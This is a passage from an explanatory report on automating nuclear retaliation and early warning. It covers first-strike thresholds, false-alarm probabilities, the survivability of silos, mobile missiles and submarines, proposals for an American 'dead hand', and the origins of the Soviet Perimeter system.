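This is the critical risk in Ellsberg's 1960 paper, written in terms of losses.

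The enemy's surviving weapons hit back after a first strike, so *k* depends on how many survive. Ellsberg recommended submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles, which would raise the Soviet threshold because a Soviet first strike could not destroy them. If striking first were as bad as being struck, *k* would be 100, and the Soviet Union would do no better by attacking even if it were certain that an American attack was coming.

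Ellsberg's example of a bad policy was a plan to put unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles could do the Soviet Union great damage if they were fired first, but Soviet forces could destroy most of them on the ground. The plan would therefore make waiting more frightening for Soviet leaders while adding almost nothing to the retaliation they would suffer if they struck first. It would also give the United States more to gain from a first strike, which Soviet planners would notice. Ellsberg warned that if the threshold for attacking were low enough, an attack could look like a rational response even to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

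Automated retaliation can resemble either the submarines or the unprotected missiles. Suppose *k* is 60 for a rival. In calm times the rival puts the chance of an attack at 5%, so its expected loss from waiting is 5 and it has no reason to strike. Its opponent then automates retaliation.

Suppose the opponent buries the system so deep that it would work after any first strike. The rival can no longer hope to escape retaliation by killing the leadership, so *k* rises to 95. The rival also expects the system to make mistakes, which raises *r* from 5% to 20%. Its expected loss is now 20 if it waits and 95 if it strikes, so it still waits. It has less reason to strike than before, even though it thinks it is four times as likely to be attacked.

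Now suppose the opponent builds a system that launches on warning and relies on radars and computers that a first strike could disable. *r* again rises by 15 points, but *k* stays at 60%. In calm times the rival still waits, because *r* is only 20%. But in a crisis where *r* was already 50%, it rises to 65%, above *k*, and the rival strikes.

| Opponent's system | *k* | *r* in calm times | *r* in a crisis | What the rival does in a crisis |
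|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 60 | 5% | 50% | Waits |
| Automated, survives a first strike | 95 | 20% | 65% | Waits |
| Automated, a first strike can disable it | 60 | 20% | 65% | Strikes |

The gap between *k*/100 and *r* shows how far the rival is from striking. The gap widens if the rival believes that the machine would survive a first strike, and narrows if it believes that the machine is prone to error. Automation therefore makes a first strike less attractive only if it raises *k*/100 by more than it raises *r*.

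The rival has to guess both. If it thinks the machine has a chance *s* of surviving, its average loss from striking first is 60 + 35*s*. With *r* at 65%, it waits as long as *s* is above about 14%, so even a poor chance of survival is enough to deter it. With *r* at 80%, *s* has to be above 57%. A Modern War Institute article makes a similar point about military deception, which AI is likely to make more common. Chronic uncertainty about the nuclear balance may encourage arms racing, but may also discourage a first strike, since the attacker cannot be sure what it would hit.

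This model assumes that *k* is the same whether or not the enemy was about to attack, but an enemy about to launch would probably get more missiles away, which would raise *k* and the threshold. It also gives the rival only two choices, whereas a real government that put the risk at 65% could call the other side, disperse its forces or back down. Reiter argued in a 1995 article, which Horowitz and colleagues cite, that preemptive wars almost never happen. This is somewhat reassuring, but his evidence comes from wars in which neither side had automated its nuclear launch.

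### How sensitive to make the warning system

Fears feed on each other if people act out of nervousness. A frightened homeowner is more likely to shoot. The burglar can see this and becomes more frightened, and the homeowner sees that and becomes more frightened too. Schelling realized that countries can fall into the same spiral even if their leaders stay calm, because of how they set their warning systems.

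A warning system can miss an attack by mistaking a bomber for a seagull, which leaves the country unprepared, or raise a false alarm by mistaking a seagull for a bomber, which may start a war. On a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more worried about an attack will reasonably demand less evidence before it responds. That makes a mistaken launch more likely, so its rival has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

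How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each country has a 2% chance of attacking by mistake when it feels safe, and adds to this half of whatever chance it sees on the other side. Both settle at 4%, because 2 plus half of 4 is 4. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, they settle at 20%. If each adds the whole of it, they never settle, and the risk climbs until somebody crosses the threshold. (Schelling's general condition for settling is that the two rates of reaction, multiplied together, come to less than 1.)

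Both countries would be safer with less sensitive systems. Schelling calculated that if they were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical systems, they would do best to agree to have none. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because sensitivity depends partly on how long officers would wait to be sure, which an inspector cannot see. Automation would put this standard into code that an inspector could in principle read, but the owner could change it as soon as the inspector left. Schelling suggested that the richer country might instead pay to improve the other's warning system. This can still increase false alarms, because some technical improvements lead the owner to choose a setting that produces more of them.

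Countries seem to weigh the two errors differently. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that their sensors would miss a real attack, and China has invested in AI partly for this reason. Horowitz and colleagues expect a country to run fewer risks with automation if it is confident it could retaliate, because missing an attack would be less serious for it. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also describes false alarms as particularly dangerous when one side doubts that it could retaliate.

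Some of the evidence is ambiguous no matter how good the sensors are. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country preparing to launch under attack may look the same as one preparing to attack. Each side's precautions can then make the other fear an attack.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. It sounds reliable, and an officer who hears the alarm might assume that an attack is almost certainly under way. Whether that is right depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off, which statisticians call the prior. Bayes' rule combines the two:

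chance that the alarm is real = (0.99 × prior) / (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))

If the prior probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real is about 9%. In a million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the other days, so only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

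In a grave crisis, the prior probability of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 100. Over a million such days, the same machine would raise 9,900 real alarms and 990 false ones, so an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real.

Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each day is high for peacetime, since it amounts to an attack about every 27 years. If the chance were 0.2% a year, as in the earlier calculation of the harm from accidents, only about one alarm in 185 would be real.

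These figures matter for the first-strike threshold. Suppose the alarm warns of an imminent attack while there is still time to strike first. For a state with *k* at 60, a 9% alarm is no reason to strike, but a 91% alarm is an overwhelming reason. With *k* at 95, the state would do better to wait even at 91%. Forces that can survive an attack therefore help protect their owner from a strike prompted by the other side's false alarm, as well as from deliberate aggression.

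A machine that launches whenever the alarm sounds makes no use of the prior. It would fire in peacetime on an alarm that is 91% likely to be false. Engineers could instead program it to demand more evidence when relations are calm, but someone would have to tell it how tense relations were, and a mistake would carry straight through to the launch decision. A government that believed the prior was 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000 would read a 9% alarm as a 91% one. (The Soviet Union tried to estimate the danger of an attack by computer in the 1980s.)

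Peacetime performance is also a poor guide to how good the machine is. If an attack came on one day in 10,000, a program that never raised the alarm would be right on the other 9,999. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that a long run of correct "no attack" reports can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is. They also worry about how a program trained on Russian and Chinese missiles would handle a new North Korean one.

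The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, as aircraft disperse, forces go on alert, and hackers or jammers interfere with the sensors. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 91% would fall to 50%. Operators who still relied on the peacetime rate would be far too confident just when they were most inclined to believe the alarm.

A second sensor helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If two systems as good as this one both raise the alarm, an attack is about 99% likely even at a prior of 1 in 10,000. This is why it makes sense to wait until radar confirms what the satellites report. This argument fails if one piece of software interprets both sets of signals, because a single bug or hack could then produce both alarms. Waiting also takes minutes, and a state that automates to save time will be tempted to skip this step.

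A leader who orders a launch because of a false alarm acts both deliberately and by mistake. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* concludes that deliberate and unintended nuclear use can't be sharply separated. Putting a person in charge of the launch therefore prevents only some accidents. A person who has only the alarm to go on is as likely as a machine to launch by mistake.

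### When both sides automate

If both sides automate, each side's machines react to the other's. In a talk on his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons could affect deterrence by acting faster and reducing people's control over battlefield choices (summarized in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*).

The stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a civilian example of fast machines reacting to each other. American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A large automated sale had come when investors were already nervous, and other trading programs responded by selling too or by withdrawing from the market. Each program followed its own rules, and no one had planned a crash. A five-second trading pause in one futures market helped stop the fall.

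Two armed countries could produce something similar with rules that each look prudent in isolation. Suppose each country has five levels of alert and a rule to go one level above the other. A faulty sensor moves the first country from level 1 to level 2. The second then goes to 3, the first to 4, and the second to 5. These three reactions take 18 hours if officials spend six hours on each, but 18 seconds if software spends six seconds on each.

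The slow version gives the two governments three chances to ask what is going on. Schelling remarked that the homeowner and the burglar could agree not to shoot if they could talk and check that they understood each other. Brinkmanship also needs time, because a growing risk of war puts pressure on an adversary only if the adversary can still give way. At machine speed, the risk would grow before anyone could make a demand, let alone accept one.

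When both sides automate retaliation, their risks of accidental launch also add up. If each system has a 0.1% chance a year of launching by accident, and each responds to any launch by the other, the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange is about 0.2% a year. Neither government could decide to absorb a single stray missile and wait for an explanation. Horowitz and colleagues note that some kinds of automation, such as those that speed up reactions, may be helpful when one side has them but harmful when both do.

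The comparison with the stock market is imperfect because an exchange can halt trading and cancel bad trades, but nobody can halt both sides of a nuclear crisis or recall a missile. A ballistic missile also takes up to half an hour to fly between continents, however quickly a computer launches it. So machine speed is likely to matter most before any nuclear launch, in alerts, cyberattacks and conventional fighting.

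Horowitz has long considered conventional war the greater worry. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that he sees "some risk" in automated early warning and a potentially "large risk" in the effect of conventional autonomous weapons on crises, since fighting at machine speed can bring defeat as well as victory sooner. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a government that fears losing before it can react might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, predelegate authority, automate part of the launch process or plan to strike first. Each of these steps protects the government against acting too late but also gives its opponent a reason to raise *r*.

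In 2026 Horowitz also made the counterargument that a fast conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, because war plans involving nuclear weapons already allow for a conventional war going badly and quickly. He added that militaries want weapons that work and that they control. He granted that this is less reassuring where the same command system serves both nuclear and conventional forces, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other.

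### Whether faster warning buys time

Speed can also encourage caution. Horowitz argues that if software recognizes a launch sooner, the leader has longer to think and may rely less on snap judgment. In Blair's timetable, the warning teams finish their assessment about three minutes after the first detection, and the president has at most seven minutes to decide. Software that finished the assessment in 30 seconds could give the president another two and a half minutes, which would be useful but would still leave little time to decide on a nuclear war.

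Better accuracy might help more than speed. Suppose AI cut false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000 without missing more attacks. With a prior probability of attack of 1 in 10,000, an alarm would then be about 50% likely to be real instead of 9%. There would also be a tenth as many false alarms for anyone to misread. Horowitz and colleagues add that a clearer view of an adversary's forces could reassure leaders that no attack is coming. An adversary that knows its forces are this visible also has less hope of achieving surprise. But the same view makes its missiles easier to find and destroy, which makes a first strike against them less dangerous for the attacker.

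Leaders benefit from the extra minutes only if they get to use them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", as the Modern War Institute reports. Speeding up a decision is different from giving leaders more time to make it. A military that processes a warning two minutes faster could give those minutes to the president, or use them to launch more missiles from their silos before the attack lands. Faster enemy missiles could also cancel out the gain.

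Leaders would also have to trust the system to the right degree. Horowitz expects people to rely too much on new military technology for a time, and then to trust it less than it deserves. A president who doesn't believe the system won't be reassured when it correctly reports that no attack is under way.

### Deciding under attack

A more direct remedy is to stop trying to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted strategic forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" on warning of an attack. Winnefeld's delayed order, which takes effect some hours later unless the president cancels it, is a modern attempt at this. Falcone and colleagues call this approach "decide under attack" and work out how it might operate.

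The president could respond to a warning by ordering some or all of the nuclear forces to attack after a delay. For example, submarines and land-based missiles might prepare while the bombers stayed on the ground, to avoid alarming the other side if the warning proved false. The president could change the order as evidence came in, for instance to keep the response proportionate to the attack.

Delay reduces both dangers that Winnefeld saw in launch on warning: responding to a false alarm and hesitating over a real attack. Half an hour after a missile warning, leaders can be nearly certain whether warheads have exploded, and no longer have to rely on a probability of 9% or 91%. Falcone and colleagues add that an adversary could no longer hope to paralyze the president by mixing a real attack with false signals, and that a terrorist who faked an attack would have to keep up the deception for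 hours.

This combination is attractive in terms of the first-strike threshold. An adversary that believes in the delayed order expects retaliation even if it kills the president, so *k* goes up. The president can cancel the order after a false alarm, so *r* need not rise much. An automated system that fired at the first warning would raise *k* as much only if it could survive an attack, and all its false alarms would add to *r*.

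But cancellation has to be very reliable. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems at once, wait for the president to give the order and then cut communications, but they reply that other channels would still work if no real attack were under way. The reliability required depends on how often presidents give such orders. If a president gave the order after every false alarm, and there was one false alarm every 1,000 days, cancellation would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time to limit accidental launches to one in 700 years, as in the earlier example. A president who gave the order only after the most convincing alarms could tolerate a less reliable system.

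Putting forces in position for a delayed attack gives a president more time to decide, but it can also look like preparation for a first strike. The adversary's own warning system may react, and its leader could then have less time to decide. Keeping the bombers grounded reduces this danger but exposes them to destruction if the adversary really is attacking.

Some pressure to launch early would remain as long as the president still had that option. Falcone and colleagues think that simply having the option pushes a president toward haste, because doing nothing after a high-confidence warning is also a decision and has political consequences. They want the United States to abandon launch under attack altogether. They cite simulations in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles survive a Russian first strike, so a president who believed the results could wait before responding.

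A country that expected to lose nearly all its missiles would have little left with which to carry out a delayed order. Its adversary would know this, so *k* would hardly rise. "Decide under attack" therefore best suits countries that already have forces able to survive a first strike. Countries that doubt they have such forces are the most tempted to automate a quick launch, and a delay could leave them unable to retaliate.

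## Estimates of whether nuclear forces can survive, and why some states might automate

A country may doubt it could retaliate after a first strike because the enemy might destroy most of its weapons, or might leave them intact but kill everyone who could order their use. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have made command systems especially vulnerable. A machine that launches only after detecting nuclear explosions guards against the loss of commanders but not of weapons, while one that launches on warning might also fire some of the weapons before they are destroyed. A state's motive for automating, and the kind of machine it would want, therefore depend on how much of its force it expects to survive.

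### Silos

States protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was undermining both methods.

Silos are the simpler case, since the attacker already knows where they are. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, calculates that the chance of two American warheads destroying one Russian silo has risen from about 79% in 1985 to 96% today, because the missile's median miss distance has fallen from 183 meters to about 120. The calculation assumes a 335-kiloton warhead and a silo that can withstand a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, and leaves out newer fuzes that would raise the chance further.

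Out of 100 silos, about 21 would have survived the 1985 attack and 4 would survive today's. Attack planners used to assign at most two warheads to each silo because the first explosions could destroy warheads that arrived later, but Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a third warhead raises the chance of destroying a silo to 99.2%. On average, fewer than one silo in 100 would then survive, though there would still be a 55% chance that at least one of the 100 did.

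Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. A warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its yield, so one that lands twice as close can destroy the same target with an eighth of the yield. Small warheads that explode in the air produce little fallout. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that a future disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

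### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they move often and hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. An attacker has to find the trucks before it can destroy them.

According to Press, American forces prepare in peacetime by learning an adversary's routes and radio habits, placing sensors where its launchers or submarines are likely to pass, and practicing following them. Radar satellites can watch in darkness and through cloud, drones can circle near a border for long periods, and ground sensors can pick up the vibration of a heavy vehicle. AI can compare this data with the known habits, separate probable launchers from ordinary trucks, and predict where they will go next. Someone then has to send each location to a weapon, the weapon has to get there, and another sensor has to check that the launcher is destroyed.

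Lieber and Press assume that satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes while drones and other aircraft fill some of the gaps. Horowitz and colleagues reply that the attacker would also have to process the images accurately, on a large scale and fast enough to use in planning a strike.

The delay matters because the target keeps moving. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h and 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the explosion. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover the area. Cutting the delay to 15 minutes reduces the number to about a dozen. This might be possible with a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path, which Pimpale expects to cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. (Launchers that keep to the roads would be easier to hit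 than this, but circles don't fit together neatly, so covering the whole area would take more warheads.)

A drone that kept the launcher in view would solve the problem if it could steer the warhead, but Press notes that American nuclear missiles generally don't rely on outside signals in flight, partly because an enemy might manipulate those signals. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, raises the possibility of using a conventionally armed drone already circling nearby, which could strike much sooner. Such a drone would first have to survive over hostile territory.

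*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 MIT thesis, simulated how well radar satellites could track mobile launchers and used the results to plan attacks on model arsenals. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it. MacDonald concluded that such satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles in a way that affected stability.

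Pimpale responds to estimates like this by arguing that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, because so much of the cost is engineering and paperwork. The evidence is only partly convincing. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating both would make the products only two or three times cheaper, so AI would also have to cut most production costs to reach a factor of ten. Pimpale thinks it could, since the price of many components mainly reflects design and testing. But even at a tenth of the price, MacDonald's satellites would still be vulnerable to the countermeasures.

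### Submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so submarine hunters rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines make very little. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that submarines are sometimes quiet enough to collide with each other.

AI might help navies find submarines by combining faint signals from different sensors. Besides sonar, these include magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull and radar satellites that may pick up the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Suppose 10 submarines are hiding in an ocean that a navy has divided into a million squares, and each kind of sensor wrongly reports a submarine in 1% of the empty squares. One sensor alone gives about 10,000 false contacts. If the navy counts only the squares where two independent sensors both report a submarine, about 100 false contacts remain, and requiring a third leaves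 about one. But if each sensor detects a real submarine only half the time, all three will detect only one or two of the ten. A machine-learning program could do better by giving more weight to strong signals and to places where submarines usually go, but reducing false contacts would still mean missing more submarines.

A submarine's detected position also soon becomes outdated. Three hours later, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 30 km. Pimpale proposes finding submarines with radar and laser satellites and then following them with underwater drones. The lasers reach down to about 200 meters, but only in clear weather. Horowitz doubts the drones could do this, since a small vehicle has little power and communicating underwater is difficult. Even monitoring the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that navies would need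 better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Some of those sensors would have to be in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

Submarines have been vulnerable before. Soviet boats were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. Press writes that the United States at times followed every Soviet submarine at sea, and that the Soviet Union often didn't know which side had the advantage. He uses the term "fail-deadly" to describe how a country's safest weapons can become its most vulnerable without any sign of the change.

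Experts disagree about whether this could happen again soon. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi thought the oceans were not close to becoming transparent, meaning that submarines could be easily detected. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist, was "profoundly worried" and would not bet on hiding something as large as a submarine for even the next five to ten years.

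Forecasts of this kind depend on the pace of research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems that AI agents could attack by trying thousands of ideas cheaply. A navy would struggle to respond quickly to a new detection method. The first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century.

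### Decoys and the last missile

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the target's nuclear forces at once. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 mobile launchers, and the outcomes are independent, it has an 8% chance of destroying them all. At 99% per launcher, the chance rises to 61%, and a 90% chance would require about 99.8% per launcher. In practice, failures would probably cluster, because one bad assumption or one effective trick would affect many launchers. That makes a perfect strike somewhat more likely than these figures suggest, but it also makes it more likely that many launchers survive.

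Submarines, mobile launchers and silos together are harder to attack than any of them alone. Press points out that hunting mobile launchers takes time, which would warn the other side that a wider attack was under way. But missile defenses might stop a few surviving missiles, so the attacker may not need to destroy every one.

Opinions differ on how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Horowitz and colleagues think even a low probability that one weapon would survive and be used to retaliate could be enough. Press observes that nearly all nuclear-armed states have rejected this view for their own forces and tried to make retaliation certain.

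The defender can also use deception. Winter-Levy suggests jamming sensors or playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Press notes a debate, which includes Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), over whether AI might be as useful for fooling sensors as for interpreting them. If a country with 50 launchers adds 200 decoys that the attacker's software cannot distinguish from real launchers, the attacker has to hit 250 targets. The decoys don't need to work perfectly, since an attacker that wants to be 99.8% sure of destroying each launcher can hardly ignore a vehicle that has a 5% chance of being one.

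Press replies that machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise, and that it will improve as hunters collect more data on real launchers and submarines. But they will collect most of that data in peacetime, and a careful defender would keep its best decoys and hiding places for a war. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the hiders and hunters as evolving together, so an estimate that assumes only one side's technology improves will be misleading.

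### Warning time and an American "dead hand"

The main American argument for automating retaliation is that warning times are shrinking. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut that time to half an hour or less, and a hypersonic cruise missile might allow only six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin also feared that Russia could open an attack by destroying parts of the command system with stealthy cruise missiles.

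Orbital weapons could shorten the warning further. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines missiles that put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completes a circuit. They could approach the United States from outside the view of its north-facing radars and attack its leaders with very little warning. Over 10,000 km, a missile used this way can deliver only a third to a half of its normal payload. Because these weapons can evade missile defenses, they might also improve stability by making their owner more confident that it could retaliate.

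Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to attack first if intelligence indicated that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, giving them equally little warning and a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin found drawbacks in all three and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and order the launch.

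*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) develops the idea of automating nuclear retaliation. Soon after an election, the president would work through a range of possible attacks and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, the system itself would match the incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorize the chosen response. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary. To prevent mistakes, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

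Manual mode has considerable advantages. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would first face the decision about whether to retaliate during a real attack. Working through the options in advance would help, with or without automation.

Automatic mode is harder to defend. It would not help against stealthy cruise missiles, which Blair expects to arrive undetected. Requiring the algorithms to agree would prevent some errors, but algorithms that read the same faulty sensor may all make the same mistake. If each of three algorithms recognized 95% of real attacks and their errors were independent, all three would recognize only 86%. A person would have to decide in the other 14%, with less time left. The president would also switch the system on during a crisis, when false alarms may be more common. The software would still identify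 the kind of attack under way, even though Lowther and McGiffin stress that the president, not the AI, makes the decision. A mistake in that identification would trigger the wrong response, or a response when there was no attack.

McGuire argues that automating the decision would add "substantial risk for minimal benefit" for the United States, which has already planned for the loss of its leaders and has officers who can be expected to carry out an order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that fear of decapitation is a reason to automate, but they would address that fear by strengthening the forces and command links that must survive an attack. This is close to Lowther and McGiffin's own first alternative. Making forces more survivable can be politically difficult, though. Winter-Levy notes that the United States never put nuclear missiles on its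 highways because the public would not have accepted them.

### Confidence and risk-taking

In 2026 Horowitz generalized the connection between vulnerability and automation, hypothesizing that the more confident a nuclear state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. This refers to the state's confidence before it adds any AI. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to test the hypothesis.

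The United States fits the hypothesis. It has a large submarine force, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in nuclear decisions. McGuire recalls that in 2021, when he proposed a pledge to keep AI out of these decisions, Defense Department colleagues found the idea odd because they couldn't see why anyone would use AI that way. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers wanted the new B-21 to have a crew, saying "I like the man in the loop".

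Russia fits this pattern less well, because it has a large and varied arsenal but has still shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo and a possible bomber. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional forces being weaker than America's, which may force it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. McGuire thinks Russian leaders automate because they don't trust their people to carry out a launch order. Horowitz similarly argues that autocrats who fear disobedience may prefer a machine, though they may also dislike giving up control to one. Fear of attack and distrust of officers are both reasons to expect automation in Russia, so it is impossible to tell from the Russian case which matters more.

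China is a better test because its forces were vulnerable for decades. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modeled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in every case. Yet China's best-documented response has been to build more weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, and Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank, interprets the buildup as an attempt to secure a second-strike capability. In 2024 China also agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vulnerability therefore doesn't necessarily lead to automation, at least for a country that can afford more missiles. But little is known publicly about what China has automated.

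Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be more tempted to automate, because both may see themselves as highly vulnerable and neither could easily match a stronger rival's spending. The evidence for this is thin. *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia* (Bowers 2022) describes North Korea's arms competition with South Korea as both nuclear and conventional, and accurate conventional missiles can also threaten nuclear forces. That gives North Korea a motive to automate, but doesn't show that it has. For Pakistan, Horowitz only infers the temptation from its vulnerability. If the hypothesis is right, the states most likely to automate would also be the least willing to sign a ban on automatic launch.

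Confidence in the AI itself matters too. Horowitz expects people to trust it too much at first, then too little, and eventually, with experience, about the right amount. In experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Horowitz cites, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Accidents and disappointments can then make people too wary. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones.

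The cycle also affects attackers. A government that trusts its software too much might believe the software has located every enemy launcher, and attack. Horowitz adds that a little distrust can be useful, since it keeps operators checking. Nuclear states may also be at different stages of the cycle, so a cautious government could face one that trusts its own software too much.

### What leaders believe

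Survivability models are most useful for estimating what an attack would require. MacDonald's satellite count and Press's silo calculation follow from stated assumptions, so anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how the result changes. But these models cannot show how well the United States is currently tracking a particular Chinese launcher. Press thinks nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure that, and that even Russia and China are probably unsure whether their own forces would survive.

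Leaders act on how vulnerable they believe their forces are, and they may underestimate or overestimate the danger. Soviet submarines were at times more exposed than Moscow realized, and a danger it didn't know about gave it no motive to automate. A state could also make the opposite error and automate to protect itself from a tracking ability that its rival doesn't have. Press notes that even those who doubt AI can find hidden weapons concede that it will make their operators less confident.

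China's history shows how much these beliefs can differ. According to Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, American and Soviet leaders began to think China had some ability to retaliate once it deployed a new intermediate-range missile in the mid-1970s. Chinese leaders were not confident until their missile forces could launch independently. In Wu's model for 1984, about a decade after the deployment, Chinese retaliation was still far from assured. American and Soviet leaders apparently needed much less than assured retaliation to take the Chinese force seriously.

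Even leaders' beliefs about an arsenal may not explain what they do. During a border conflict in 1969, Soviet leaders did not think China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, according to the UK government's *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*. The Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, who later defected, recalled that they did not attack because they expected a large attack to start a world war and a small one to start an endless guerrilla war. A survivability model could therefore have been right about China's weapons, and Soviet leaders could have agreed with it, but it still would not have predicted their restraint.

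## Machines and procedures built to guarantee retaliation in the Cold War

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, but only a few people could order their use, and an attack on Moscow might kill them all. The Soviets built a system called Perimeter to address this problem. Before the first explosion, leaders could use it to delegate the decision to retaliate, and it could send the launch order by rocket if every other communication link had failed.

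### Why the Soviet Union built it

In the late 1960s, Soviet missile designers disagreed about how to use the country's missiles in a war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that a government commission settled the dispute by recommending that the country ride out an attack and retaliate with its surviving weapons. Officials also considered launch on warning but rejected it, partly because Soviet radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. Planners accepted that they would lose many weapons. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The strategy would work only if someone was alive to order the launch and the order reached the surviving forces.

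David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials leaked this part so that Moscow would know. NATO was also preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Hoffman found that in the third quarter of 1983 the Soviet commission in charge of military industry held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on President Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

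Soviet officials remembered the same fear. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews with Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defense for the Communist Party's Central Committee, recalled that his department treated the early 1980s as a prewar period and kept someone on duty every night. He thought the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

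These events explain why Soviet leaders wanted Perimeter urgently, but probably not why they started it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) dates the scheme to the 1970s. Varfolomei Korobushin, a general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile force, told Hines and colleagues that in 1977 the Soviets developed a system for ordering launches, in response to American flying command posts. That was three years before PD-59 and six before the first Pershings arrived. The system still had problems in 1984, when the army assigned Valery Yarynich, a colonel who specialized in communications, to fix them. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012).

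### From activation to launch

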